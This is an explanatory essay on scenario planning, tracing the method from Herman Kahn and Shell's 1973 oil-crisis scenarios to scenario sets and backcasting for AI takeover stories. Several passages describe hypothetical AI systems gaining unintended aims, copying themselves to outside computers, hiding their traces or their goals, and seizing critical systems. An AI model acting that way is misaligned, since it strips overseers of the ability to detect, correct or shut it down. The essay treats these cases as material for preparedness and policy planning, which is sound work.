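# Scenario planning and wargaming applied to stories of AI takeover

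## What is a scenario, and how does it differ from a forecast?

A scenario is a description of one way the future could unfold, written to help people think or make decisions. Defence analysts in the United States began writing scenarios in the 1950s, large companies followed around 1970, and governments now use them for threats such as climate change and pandemics. People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) write scenarios too. Many of these end in an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over human affairs and people cannot take it back. Readers disagree sharply about the value of these stories, at least partly because some treat a scenario as if it were a forecast.

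A forecast is a statement of what will happen, or how probable it is, that someone can score against events. For example, a family driving to the airport might forecast a 10 per cent chance of missing their plane. The family can learn little from one trip about whether that figure was any good, but over many trips they can measure how accurate their forecasts are. A common measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). If the family misses the plane, the 10 per cent forecast scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, and if they catch it, 0.01. A perfect score is 0, and someone who answers 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25.

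In a scenario for the same morning, a lorry breaks down on the bridge at half past eight, police close a lane, drivers crowd onto the only other road, and the family reaches the check-in desk ten minutes after it has shut. Nobody can score this for accuracy, because nobody predicted that a lorry would break down. The scenario prompts the family to look up the trains, which would be just as useful if the obstacle turned out to be a flood.

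A story is plausible if it could happen given what is known, and judging this does not require a number for how likely it is. The lorry story is plausible because lorries do break down and there is only one other road. A story in which every driver in the county runs out of petrol in the same minute is not plausible. Probability measures how likely a story is. The family might put the chance of some blockage on the bridge at one in fifty, and the chance of that particular lorry blocking it at half past eight at far less, since each added detail can only lower the figure.

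### Should a scenario carry a probability?

Scenario planners have argued for decades over whether to assign probabilities to scenarios or only judge them plausible. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) collects the arguments against assigning them, which come mostly from planners trained at the oil company Shell and at two consultancies close to it. They argue that probabilities give a false impression of precision. They also warn that once one scenario is labeled "most likely", managers plan for it and forget the rest, even though an unlikely scenario may pose the worst threat. In practice, a team can usually agree that a story is plausible but can rarely agree on its odds.

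*Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability*, by Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde, makes a more technical objection to assigning probabilities. Probabilities require a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes, and nobody can write one for the distant future because that future will include events nobody has thought of yet. Shell's planners avoided probabilities for this reason in the 1970s and 1980s. The paper also borrows an example of a woman who bets on tennis. In one match, she knows both players well and expects it to be very close. In a second, she has never heard of either player. In a third, she knows that a professional is facing an amateur, but not which is which. She gives each player a 50 per cent chance in all three matches, yet many people in her place would bet only on the first, where they know the players. Someone who puts the chance of an AI takeover at 50 per cent,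 or at 5, might be in any of her positions, and a reader can't tell which from the number alone.

Millett himself takes the other side and would use probabilities where the team has the time and budget for them and is comfortable with the idea. In more than 100 projects, he found that teams that promised to treat all their scenarios equally drifted towards the ones they found interesting, which tended to reflect company culture and wishful thinking. Having to state a probability, and to revise it as evidence comes in, makes people explain assumptions that would otherwise stay hidden. Millett ran a consultancy that used such methods, so his view should be treated with some caution, but the drift he observed is a problem for the purists even if they reject his remedy. He is also willing to call scenarios forecasts, but only by stretching "forecast" to cover any considered expectation about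 the future. The lorry story is still not a forecast in the narrower sense of a statement that can be scored.

### Three kinds of scenario

Some of the confusion arises because people use the word "scenario" to mean different things. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) sorts scenarios by what the user needs to know.

A predictive scenario describes what we expect to happen. The family expects to arrive at half past nine, or at ten if it rains. Exploratory scenarios describe what can happen, so the family would imagine the lorry, the flood and the empty road without choosing among them. A normative scenario starts from a target and describes how to reach it. The family must be at the desk by ten, so they work backwards to when the alarm has to ring.

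Predictive scenarios don't fit easily with the other kinds. Börjeson and colleagues admit that early writers on scenarios would not have called them scenarios at all, but keep the term because so many practitioners use it. A single study can also mix the kinds. The distinction matters for AI because a story with dates is easily read as a prediction even when its author meant to explore possibilities, and readers still dispute how to take AI 2027, the best known of the dated stories. Stories in which people keep control of AI are usually normative, meaning that the author picks a good ending first and then looks for a way to reach it.

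### From nuclear war to business planning

The method began with Herman Kahn, a physicist who joined the RAND Corporation, a military research institute, in 1947. He specialised in the Monte Carlo method, which estimates odds by running many randomised trials, but he came to distrust such calculations because of what they left out. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) traces this change to a distinction that Kahn drew with his colleague Irwin Mann. "Statistical uncertainty" concerns random variation, and mathematics can handle it. "Real uncertainty" arises because people start from different assumptions and want different things, and no computer could work out how the Air Force should weigh civilian lives against military ones. For problems of this second kind, Kahn wrote hypothetical stories of how a nuclear war might start and unfold. Each had to show, step by step,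 how a situation could come about and what each actor could do at each step to prevent it, divert it or help it along. The humorist Leo Rosten suggested the name "scenario" because he thought "screenplay" was not dignified enough. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2019) repeats an account that Kahn liked the name because it emphasised making a story more than forecasting.

Kahn left RAND in 1961 and co-founded the Hudson Institute, which sold the method more widely. In *The Year 2000* (1967), he and Anthony Wiener described a surprise-free scenario, in which the trends that decision makers already expect continue, along with a series of variations on it. They added that thirty-three years without surprises would be very surprising. Nearly 100 companies paid for the institute's next big study, on the future of the corporation, and Fosbrook reports that planners from Shell first encountered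 scenarios at the institute's seminars. The word then changed meaning in business. Kahn had used it for a sequence of events, but by Millett's account, Pierre Wack at Shell and Ian Wilson at General Electric used it for alternative states of the world at some future date, however the world got there. Wilson's team attached rough probabilities to its four futures for the American consumer market, while Wack's team attached none to its two futures for oil, and Shell's version became the famous one. Takeover stories are closer to Kahn's scenarios, because the steps matter a great deal in them as points where somebody might have intervened.

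### What the definitions have in common

Spaniol and Rowland concluded that the confusion scholars complain of over the word "scenario" is largely a myth. They searched writing on scenario planning going back to 1967 for the phrases "a scenario is" and "scenarios are", found 405 passages, and kept the 77 that were definitions. They then grouped the 26 most common terms in those definitions. The largest group, with 100 uses, placed scenarios in the future. Words for outside events and conditions that planners cannot control had 70 uses, as did words for being possible, plausible and consistent. Another 59 uses were words for a story or description. The last two groups concerned scenarios in the plural, with 57 uses referring to sets or systems and 23 to alternatives that differ from one another.

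That may be a little too optimistic. Their library came mainly from one school, that of Shell and its consultants, which values plausibility over probability, so it is not surprising that plausibility ranks high. They also excluded every statement of what a scenario is not, to keep words like "forecast" from inflating the count. This was sensible, but it means the result cannot show how many scholars define a scenario by contrast with a forecast.

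Still, the list is a useful check on AI takeover stories, most of which meet only part of it. They are narratives set in the future, but many appear alone, and planners expect a scenario set, meaning several contrasting scenarios designed to be used together. An AI company's own decisions would also help bring about a takeover, so for the company it is not really an outside event.

### AI takeover scenarios and the view that rejects them

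In a typical takeover scenario, a company trains a system more capable than any before it, the system acquires aims that its makers did not intend, and the author follows events until people can no longer stop it. The system usually is, or becomes, a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The discussion site LessWrong collects such stories under the heading *AI Risk Concrete Stories*, with the stated purpose of making abstract risks more tangible. Specialists also use the term "threat models", which Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI strategy, defines as descriptions of existential catastrophes and the pathways that lead to them. Threat models also cover human misuse of AI, reckless racing between developers, and accidents. A takeover scenario is about AI that acts against human control, though any of these other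 risks could start the story.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, think this picture is mistaken. On their normal-technology view, AI will spread slowly and stay controllable, as earlier general technologies did. The usual comparison is with electricity, because factory owners needed decades to rebuild their plants around it. Even after a powerful AI system was invented, hospitals, banks and armies would take time to hand their work over to it, which would give people time to notice faults and correct them. Someone who holds this view can accept that AI is advancing very fast in the laboratory and still expect no takeover.

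### Too detailed or too vague

Sceptical readers can object to a detailed takeover story by saying that events will surely not go like that. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains a story about an AI called Sable, concede this in *Why did you pick this setup?*, on the book's website. They write that every detail is an opportunity to be wrong, and that critics of any given story could easily find details that make it look implausible. They call their own story "more plausible, and thus less realistic", because they expect the real future to be full of oddities that no reader would accept in fiction.

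If a scenario's author leaves out the details and says only that a superintelligence would find a way, critics can complain that nothing could count against the story. When a reader suggests cutting the power, the author can reply that the AI would have copied itself elsewhere. If the reader says someone would notice the copying, the author can add that the AI would have hidden the traces. Every objection can be answered this way if the author lets "far better than the best humans" become "able to do anything". A claim that no observation could disprove is not much use to someone who has to make a decision. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain of untestability in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, their reply to critics of their company who say its work will destroy the world. They argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's book does not contain the evidence that its title promises.

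Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the ending can be predictable even when the route is not. Their story, they say, might have begun with a breakthrough in how AI systems learn or remember, or with a stall of many years before someone found a better algorithm. Or AI might have spread through the economy without any breakthrough until it could push people aside if it tried. If nearly all such paths end in the same place, it matters little which one an author picks. The story then illustrates the conclusion, and the general arguments in the rest of the book have to support it.

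This is a fair reply to the complaint about detail, but a weaker one to the complaint about untestability, because a reader who doubts the general arguments has no reason to think that the paths converge. Yudkowsky and Soares invite doubters to write a detailed story in which all goes well, and report that the AI in such stories tends to be unrealistically easy to align (to give the aims its makers want) or unrealistically powerless. But Narayanan and Kapoor dispute how much power is realistic for an AI to have.

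### "How likely is it?" and "What would we do if?"

A forecaster tries to estimate how likely a takeover story is. Forecasters normally start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, but AI takeover has no similar events to count. Convergence Analysis lists further signs that AI is hard to forecast. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress, forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus only narrowly beat chance. On a different set of yes-or-no AI questions, the site's Brier score was 0.207, slightly better than the 0.25 a person would get by always answering 50 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute later had specialists and forecasters with strong track records debate threats to human survival for months. The specialists gave much higher estimates of the risk of extinction from AI, and neither group persuaded the other.

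A planner asks what we would do if an event happened. Suppose engineers at an AI company find one morning that a model has copied itself to computers outside the company. Who may order a shutdown, and does that person's authority cover the outside machines? Which records would show what the model did overnight? A company can discover that it has no answers to these questions without anyone estimating how likely the event is.

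Planners still have to consider likelihood. There are more plausible stories than anyone has time to prepare for, and preparing for one takes money and attention that could go to other dangers. Convergence Analysis recommends scenario planning because AI forecasts are so weak, but it accepts that most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others, and that someone then has to decide which scenarios are more likely. A rough guess is enough for planning a drive to the airport, but guesses about the likelihood of an AI takeover differ enormously, and planners have not agreed on how unlikely a scenario must be before it isn't worth planning for.

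## How did Shell use scenarios in the 1970s?

The most famous success claimed for scenario planning is Shell's preparation for the 1973 oil crisis. That October, during the Yom Kippur War, Arab producers imposed an oil embargo on Western governments that supported Israel. The price of crude oil rose from around $2.50 a barrel to $11 within weeks, according to Shell (2013), the company's history of its own scenarios. Shell's planners had been telling managers for more than a year to expect a disruption.

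Pierre Wack, who led the scenario team, described its work in two *Harvard Business Review* articles. The first, *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985), tells the story from the beginning, and later writers have relied on it heavily. It needs some checking, because Wack was writing about his own success more than ten years afterwards. Fosbrook points out that the details come mostly from Shell insiders and from historians whom Shell commissioned. Burt (2010), in *Revisiting and extending our understanding of Pierre Wack's the gentle art of re-perceiving*, counts the two articles among the most cited in the field but found little empirical research that follows them up. Jefferson (2022), who joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974, goes back to the scenario books themselves in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*. Turnbull (2022), in *‘No Solution to the Immediate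 Crisis’*, draws on Wack's papers and British government archives. Both agree with Wack on the outline, but Jefferson's dates and prices make the planners look less far-sighted.

### The planning system that Shell abandoned

In 1965 Shell introduced the Unified Planning Machinery, a computerised system for planning the whole business from the oil well to the petrol station. Its plans covered six years, the first in detail and the rest in outline, and were based on the assumption that existing trends would continue. Six years was a short horizon for an oil company, because a new facility typically took five years to bring into service and fifteen to pay off. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013), a history by a former Shell planner and a former Shell executive, reports that the system also got a lot wrong within those six years.

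Adding probabilities did not make the forecasts accurate. Jefferson describes a Shell paper from January 1971 that took a "probabilistic approach" to what producer governments would charge for their oil. Its writers apparently could not conceive of a price above $2.75 a barrel by 1975, or above $3.50 by 1985.

By then some people at Shell had been looking further ahead for several years. Ted Newland, a company veteran, recalls being put in a cubicle at the London headquarters in 1965 and told to think about the future, with no real indication of what anyone wanted from him. One Shell study that looked ahead to the year 2000 concluded that the industry could not keep expanding as it had, and that power in the oil market would pass from buyers to sellers. Shell then asked a dozen of its largest companies and divisions to look 15 years ahead.

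Wack tried out Herman Kahn's scenario method while working for Shell's French company. He considered two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would relax the rules that favoured its national oil companies. Two possible answers to each gave four scenarios. Each scenario suggested an obvious strategy, but the strategies contradicted one another, so the scenarios didn't help managers choose between them.

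The first scenarios for the whole company, in 1971, had the same fault. In one, which Wack's team copied almost whole from the old planning system, growth continued. In another, producer governments tripled their tax on oil in 1975, when they were due to renegotiate the Teheran Agreement that fixed their share. In the third, the world economy grew at half the expected rate, and in the fourth, coal and nuclear power took business from oil. Wack says top managers could do nothing with the set, although it was tidy, covered a wide range and included numbers.

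These managers regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on drilling in places where there might be no oil. For those decisions, they could use geological theory, compare similar rock formations, and spread the risk in familiar ways. The scenarios listed things that might happen but gave managers no basis for judging them. Wack called such scenarios "first-generation" and thought they were useful only for helping planners learn what to study next.

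He may have underrated the effect of the early scenarios, which seem to have influenced at least one large decision that proved an expensive mistake. Jefferson reports that Jimmy Davidson, the head of planning, later said that the early work of Newland and his colleagues led directly to Shell's investments in coal and nuclear power. One of these was the 1973 purchase of half of Gulf General Atomics, which had a design for a gas-cooled reactor. Shell eventually concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably, and Gulf bought Shell out in 1981.

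### Rain on the Ganges

The planners then asked which of the things they had treated as uncertain really were. Wack explains this with an example from India. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper basin of the Ganges, the flood will reach Rishikesh, in the foothills of the Himalayas, within two days, Allahabad three or four days later, and Benares two days after that. Someone in Benares who has heard about the rain can predict the flood even if the sky there is clear.

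Wack calls the flood at Benares a predetermined element, meaning something that has already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to appear. How the people of Benares will respond is uncertain, and if their response would greatly change what happens next, it is a critical uncertainty. Wack wanted planners to study both with equal care, since there are seldom enough predetermined elements to support a single forecast. He also thought that most errors about the future come from poor observation rather than poor reasoning, so planners first had to find out what had already happened.

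The idea of pre-determined elements is probably the most original part of the method, and the most neglected. Burt and Wright observe in *Pre-determined elements in the business environment* that it has received little attention, although people who study business have long tried to understand uncertainty.

### What the oil producers would want

By the early 1970s, Shell's planners could see that demand for imported oil was about to grow much faster. For many years, importing countries had needed about one million more barrels a day each year, and then about two million more. In the United States, domestic oil production had peaked and natural gas production levelled off in 1972. Utilities had neglected coal because they expected nuclear power to replace it, but too few nuclear plants were working. That left imported oil as the only extra energy available. Japan's economy was growing by 11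 or 12 per cent a year, and its demand for oil by about 20 per cent. Most of the additional oil would have to come from the Middle East.

Forecasters at oil companies generally assumed that producing countries would supply whatever customers wanted. Wack's team instead asked what each country's government would want to do, given how much oil it had left, how badly it needed money, and how much money it could usefully spend at home, which they called its absorptive capacity.

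Iran had plenty to spend money on. The planners expected companies to find more oil there than they pumped over the next five years, but they expected the reserves to start shrinking in the five years after that. An Iranian government that foresaw this would stop trying to sell more oil and try to raise the price instead. The planners saw no hostility to the West in this. "If we were Iranian, we would behave the same way," Wack writes.

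Saudi Arabia had a different reason to limit production. By an oil company's reasoning, it should have been producing 20 million barrels a day by 1985, but its government could not have found sensible uses for all the revenue. The surplus would have lost value to inflation in foreign banks, while oil left in the ground would probably have become more valuable. The Saudi oil minister, Sheikh Yamani, said much the same publicly in early 1972.

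The planners then sorted the main exporters by reserves and by absorptive capacity, meaning how much oil revenue a country could put to use. Indonesia had a large population and an enormous need for funds but not enough oil, while Saudi Arabia had enough oil but didn't need the funds. Wack says that no country had ample amounts of both, so none had both the means and the motive to keep pace with the growth in demand. The planners concluded that producers would limit supply and prices would jump.

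The argument is impressive, but it is less certain than the flood, because a government can act against its own interest or see that interest differently from a planner in London. The reasoning about surplus money was also open to question. Many people at Shell, including some of the scenario team, expected the richest exporters to have trouble using their revenues, but Jefferson says they had no serious problem doing so after 1973.

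Wack's team had produced a forecast that left the date and the consequences open. This somewhat blurs the contrast Shell's planners liked to draw between forecasts and scenarios. It also bears on stories of AI takeover, because Yudkowsky and Soares, who hold that nearly all routes lead to the same ending, are in effect claiming that takeover is a predetermined element. A reader can then ask them for the equivalent of Wack's tables of reserves and revenues, showing what has already happened and why the rest follows from it.

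### Two families of scenarios

In September 1972, Wack spent three hours presenting the results to Shell's top management. He drew the future as a river that forked into two streams, each of which divided into three. One stream was the A family of scenarios, in which the oil supply was disrupted, and the other was the B family, in which it somehow was not.

All the A scenarios began with the same disruption and differed in the response. In the first, private companies dealt with the shortage. In the second, governments stepped in with measures such as subsidies for energy companies and limits on consumption. In the third, nobody found a solution in time and there was an energy crisis. The Ganges example suggests the same structure, with the flood in every story and a different reaction in each.

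Wack thought the A family of scenarios was much more likely, but he included the B family because Shell's managers disagreed. They expected to go on finding oil, building refineries, ordering tankers and expanding their markets. If he had simply told them they were wrong, they could have ignored him. In the B scenarios, he started from their conclusion that there would be enough oil and spelled out what else would have to be true.

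In the first, B1, demand stayed low enough for supply to keep up, but this required about ten years of poor economic growth. That had seemed plausible during the 1971 downturn, but by 1972 a boom was starting, and it was hard to believe that voters in rich countries would accept a decade of rising unemployment. In B2, the world muddled through because producers were accommodating and consumers had the foresight to cut their oil use immediately. Wack admits that he could not justify B2 rationally, but he kept it because the worst does not always happen. Shell later used it to check plans that managers had made with the A scenarios in mind.

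### The three miracles

In the last scenario, B3, demand for oil kept growing and the industry met it. Most of the managers were planning for this future. The planners called it the "three-miracles" scenario because it required three very unlikely things to happen together.

The first miracle was geological. To meet the demand forecast for 1985, the world would need 24 million barrels a day from Saudi Arabia, 13 million from Africa, and 6 million from Alaska and Canada. Shell's own exploration staff put the chance of finding the necessary reserves at 30 per cent in each oil province taken individually. Wack reports only that the chance of finding them in all the provinces at once was very small, but a simple sum shows why. Suppose, as an illustration, that there are three provinces and that success in one has no bearing on success in another. The chance of succeeding in all three is then

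0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

or 2.7 per cent, about one in 37. The chance of succeeding in at least one is 1 − (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), or about 66 per cent. A manager could therefore expect to hear good news from somewhere, and might well take it as a sign that the plan was on course, even though the plan as a whole would almost certainly fail.

The calculation assumes that the provinces are independent, but they might not be. A better method of finding oil, for example, could raise the chances everywhere at once. If the provinces always succeeded or failed together, the chance of success in all three would be 30 per cent. The team was known for refusing to put probabilities on its scenarios, but it used one here. The number applied to a single question that geologists knew how to study, and its odds were much easier to estimate than those of a whole future.

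The second miracle was political. Every major producer would have to deplete its reserves as fast as its customers wanted, even if it could not spend the proceeds. Wack says even the most expansion-minded manager found this unconvincing. The third miracle was luck. In earlier crises someone had always had spare oil to sell, but in B3 producers would already be pumping all they could. B3 therefore required that there be no natural disasters, no unusually high peaks in demand and no wars in the region, where war broke out about a year after Wack's presentation.

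Shell's planners cared a great deal about plausibility, but they made their case with B3 by showing that it was implausible. This worked because B3 described what their audience already believed. Yudkowsky and Soares try something similar when they invite doubters to write a detailed story in which all goes well with AI. The test is fair only if each miracle is a real requirement. Shell's growth plans did need somebody to find the oil, producers to sell it and nothing to interrupt the flow. Any future, including the one that happens, can look miraculous if incidental details also count as miracles.

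### The phantom scenarios

After the presentation, management decided to use scenarios in the central offices and the larger operating companies, and to warn the governments of the main oil-consuming countries. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on the company's scenario archive, treats influencing outsiders in this way as central to the scenarios' purpose.

Wack writes that by 1973 the team regarded the disruption as certain and dropped the B family of scenarios. He compares Shell to a canoeist who hears white water around the bend. The planners did not know how soon the disruption would come, how high prices would go or how governments would react, but they built it into every main scenario, so in effect it became their surprise-free scenario.

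Many managers were still reluctant to stop building because the economy was booming and a company that cut back too early would lose business to its rivals. The planners responded with two "phantom" scenarios, which they considered illusions. In the first, the disruption arrived five years late, the time Shell typically needed to bring a new facility into service. In the second, it arrived fifteen years late, the time Shell typically needed to pay for one. The planners wanted to measure regret, meaning how much worse a choice turns out in a scenario than the best choice for that scenario. For example, they wanted to know how much Shell would lose if it cancelled a refinery and the old growth went on for another five years.

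This was a sensible way to treat people who disagreed. Managers could work out what it would cost to prepare needlessly for the disruption without accepting that it was coming, and Wack's team did not have to pretend that the delay was likely. The team could think of only two things that might cause a delay, and it ruled out both: a country able to spend the revenue might discover another Middle East's worth of oil, or the customers of the producing countries might seize them.

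### What Shell got wrong

The A scenarios placed the disruption in 1975, when the Teheran Agreement came up for renegotiation, but it happened in 1973. The planners had reasoned from the producers' long-term interests, which gave them no reason to expect that a war would trigger it sooner.

They also seem to have underestimated the price. *The man who saw the future*, a profile of Wack in strategy+business, says the planners warned during 1972 and early 1973 that oil could reach $10 a barrel. But Jefferson reports that the highest price in the scenario book of January 1973 was only $6.15, in the scenario called "Energy Crisis". His figure is more trustworthy because he cites the book itself. Even $6.15 was more than double the price at the time, and far closer to the price oil later reached than the $2.75 that Shell's forecasters had treated as a ceiling two years before.

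Jefferson's account also raises doubts about how certain the team was before the embargo. In May 1973 Shell's planners issued a paper that warned of a threat to the industrialised world and urged governments to attend to it. They accepted that their scenario rested on "an extreme assumption", a phrase people don't usually use for something they consider inevitable. Jefferson dates the term "the Rapids" to a scenario book of October 1974, a year after the embargo, and credits it to a colleague, Gareth Price. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani, 2005) also dates the term to 1974, though it puts the embargo a year too late. Wack presents the rapids as part of his 1973 scenarios. The team may have had the idea by then and named it later, but some of the confidence in his article could be hindsight.

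Shell also underestimated the economic damage from the oil shock. Wack says that his team ran three simulations, with the shock arriving before, during and after an ordinary downturn, and that they led Shell to prepare for a much more serious decline than it otherwise would have. But when Jefferson arrived in January 1974, he found the company's estimates of growth and inflation too optimistic, and the crisis affected both more than Shell's operating companies had anticipated.

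### Changing the managers' minds

Wack was more troubled by a different failure. After the 1972 presentation, his team took the scenarios to the next level of management in long meetings that seemed to go well. Over the following months, they found that "no more than a third" of Shell's critical decision centres were really preparing for the A scenarios. The rest had found the scenarios interesting but carried on as before. Wack does not explain how he arrived at the figure, so it is best read as an informed impression. The admission is still striking because it comes from the method's chief advocate and concerns its most celebrated use.

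Wack concluded that the team had been pursuing the wrong goal. They had tried to produce a document that would hold up when they later compared it with events, but managers do not make decisions by consulting a document. Each manager has a mental model of how the world works, which Wack called a "microcosm", built up from experience, and chooses among the options that make sense within it. Companies have one too. During a year in Japan, Wack noticed that Nippon Steel saw the steel market quite differently from the French steelmaker Usinor, and that each behaved rationally given what it saw. A manager whose model has oil demand rising smoothly for ever will read about a coming shortage, perhaps even agree with the forecast, and then approve the next refinery. Wack wrote that scenarios would be like water on a stone unless they changed the manager's model.

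The team therefore designed the 1973 scenarios around particular managers' worries. It told exploration and production managers that they were about to lose most of their concessions, the agreements that let Shell extract oil in other countries. Managers of refineries, tankers and sales, who had always seen demand for oil grow faster than the economy, learned that it would now grow more slowly. Countries would react differently, with West Germany leaning towards the market and France towards state control, so head office could no longer give everyone the same strategy. Local managers would have to work out their own from a shared picture of what was coming.

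Turnbull describes a retreat at a monastery in Lurs, in the south of France, where Wack and Newland decided to frustrate senior executives over four or five days until the tension reached breaking point. Wack believed the executives would then be able to see the logic of the scenarios. Turnbull compares the plan to the methods of a cult.

In his second article, which Fosbrook quotes, Wack says that planners collect facts about the outside world to change how decision makers see it, but that more often than not this change fails to happen. He does not dwell on the danger that a persuasive planner can leave decision makers with a worse picture of the world than they had before. His safeguard was the research on reserves, revenues and demand, which a sceptical manager could examine and dispute.

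Wack believed that the 1973 scenarios succeeded where the 1972 ones had failed because they addressed managers' deepest concerns. The evidence is thin, since the embargo began before anyone could see how much the scenarios had changed managers' behaviour. Wack writes that if any managers were still unconvinced, the events of October soon made them believers.

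## How is a set of contrasting scenarios built?

Planners usually build a scenario set by choosing critical uncertainties, listing a few possible answers to each, and combining the answers. Wack found that a set made this way could be tidy and still useless to managers, so its usefulness depends heavily on which uncertainties the planners choose and which combinations they discard.

Corin Katzke, who reviewed the methods for Convergence Analysis, calls the uncertainties "strategic parameters". The term comes from the researcher Matthijs Maas and refers to features of the world that determine which ways of governing advanced AI are suitable or workable. Common examples are how soon powerful AI arrives, how suddenly, and how hard it is to align. Katzke points out that some actors may be able to change a parameter that others have to take as given. The British government can do little about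 how many companies lead the field, but the American government could force American companies to merge.

### Two axes

The simplest method, which Wack tried in France, uses a two-by-two grid. The team picks the two uncertainties that matter most and two contrasting outcomes for each, then writes a story for each of the four boxes. For AI, the uncertainties might be whether progress will be slow or fast and whether alignment will be easy or hard. A takeover story would normally go in the box for fast progress and hard alignment, and to fill the other three, the team has to imagine how things could turn out differently.

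A grid can have more than two rows and columns. Katzke creates nine scenarios by combining three views of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive with three views of how hard it will be to make AI safe. AGI means AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. The views on timing come from the economist Anton Korinek (in about five years, in about twenty, or "business as usual"), and the views on safety come from the AI company Anthropic (optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic).

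Combining the answers can change which future someone prefers. Considering each question separately, a person might want AGI to take twenty years rather than five, and alignment to be easy rather than hard. But if alignment is easy, the extra fifteen years may only delay the benefits, so the same person might prefer AGI in five years.

Katzke estimates that people can reason through every combination of about four to six parameters at most. Hua and Belfield reached that limit when they studied whether European competition law would still work as AI developed. They had four parameters with three values each and one with six, which makes 486 combinations. They instead tested the law against each parameter separately, so they could not see most of the effects of combining them.

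### Striking out what doesn't fit

A team can handle more parameters with general morphological analysis, which the Swiss astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky developed. It lists the parameters and the possible values of each, then considers every combination that takes one value from each parameter. It removes self-contradictory combinations and groups the rest into a few scenarios.

The number of combinations grows very quickly as parameters are added. Ten parameters with five values each give 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. Reviewing each one for a minute, nonstop, would take more than 18 years.

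The team checks pairs of values instead of whole combinations. Ten parameters with five values each form 45 pairs of parameters, and each of those has 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of values. The team therefore has 45 × 25 = 1,125 judgements to make, which is tedious but possible. If two values cannot occur together, the team can discard all 5⁸, or 390,625, combinations that contain both.

Few pairs are strictly impossible, so teams often rate each pair's consistency on a scale. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), a study of the signs of future civilisations that distant astronomers might detect, scored each pair from 0 (no consistency) to 3 (high consistency) and kept only those that scored 2 or 3. An AI model supplied arguments about the pairs, and the researchers made the final judgements.

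The number of combinations that survive depends heavily on how strict the team is. Each full combination in the ten-parameter example contains 45 pairs of values. If the team rejected a tenth of all pairs, scattered at random, about 9,765,625 × 0.9⁴⁵ ≈ 85,000 combinations would survive. If it rejected a quarter, about 23 would. Real rejections are not random, but two careful teams could still end up with very different sets because one was slightly more willing to call a pair implausible. Checking pairs also misses contradictions that appear only when three values are combined.

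### A small example

Suppose a team chooses three parameters for AI. Progress can be slow, steady or explosive, alignment can be easy or hard, and there can be one, two or many leading developers. That gives 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 combinations. In the table below, combinations with the same letter belong to the same scenario.

| Progress and alignment | One leader | Two leaders | Many leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
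| Slow, easy | struck out | A | A |
| Slow, hard | struck out | A | A |
| Steady, easy | B | B | B |
| Steady, hard | C | C | C |
| Explosive, easy | D | E | struck out |
| Explosive, hard | F | F | struck out |

The team keeps fourteen combinations. It strikes out slow progress with one leader, because rivals would catch up with a company that had stalled. It also strikes out explosive progress with many leaders, because the first developers to use AI to speed up their own research would leave the others behind.

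The team then groups the combinations that lead to much the same story, which leaves six scenarios. Slow progress gives people time to find and correct faults however hard alignment is, so the four combinations with slow progress become scenario A. In D, one developer controls an obedient superintelligence, and in E two rivals each have one, which is different enough to need a separate scenario. In F, the takeover scenario, the number of developers matters less because none of them controls what it has built.

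Someone could dispute each of these steps. A lone company might keep its lead in a slow field if investors abandoned its rivals. People might lose control gradually in scenario C, or even in A, by handing over one decision after another. The finished set would show takeover only in F, so a reader who saw just the six stories might conclude that takeover requires explosive progress, a link the team had only assumed.

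### Clusters from a survey

A team can also ask outside experts to help with the sorting. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, listed 14 parameters, ranging from the speed of progress to corporate governance, with three or four values each. These give 15,116,544 combinations. The researchers asked AI specialists and risk analysts to rate how likely each value was and how large its impact would be, and received 79 sets of answers on likelihood and 42 on impact. They averaged the ratings for each pair of values and used the K-means algorithm to group pairs with similar ratings.

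With k-means, the user has to choose the number of groups beforehand. Kilian and colleagues settled on four scenarios, which they called "balancing act", "accelerating change", "shadow intelligent networks" and "emergence".

Katzke objects that the four scenarios are only as good a guide to the future as the expert opinions behind them. Those opinions are hard to interpret. The respondents gave general AI a likelihood of 42 per cent within 20 years, 66 per cent in 20 to 40 years, and 43 per cent after more than 40 years. Only one of these outcomes can happen, yet the figures add up to 151 per cent, so they can't be probabilities in the ordinary sense. Kilian and colleagues also acknowledge a strong Western bias among the people they surveyed.

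Grouping developments by similar ratings can also put unrelated ones together, since two developments can be equally likely and equally serious but have no connection. The researchers did study which ratings rose and fell together, but that shows how experts' opinions are related, which may differ from how the events are related. The method is still useful for summarising what experts in a field believe, though it is less suited to finding a future they have overlooked.

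### Working back from the ending

In backcasting, the author chooses the ending first and works back to the present. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written to help British officials test policy, recommends backcasting as one use of a scenario set. Officials describe the future they want in 2030 and work out the sequence of actions that would lead to it. They then separate what the government controls from what it can only influence.

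If officials wanted every hospital to be able to switch off any AI system in 2030 without harming patients, hospitals would have to rehearse this in 2029. They could do that only if their suppliers' products could run without the AI, and suppliers would be unlikely to build this in before 2028 unless contracts required it. So somebody would have to draft the contract terms in 2027.

An author can also start from a bad ending and work backward. In the Government Office's "Take-Off" scenario, an AI system with hidden goals controls critical systems by 2030. For that to happen, people must have given it access and ignored the warning signs. In the scenario, they ignored the signs because of an arms race with China and because the system was very good at hiding its aims. Each step is a point where someone could have acted differently, and Kahn wanted his stories of nuclear war to show such points.

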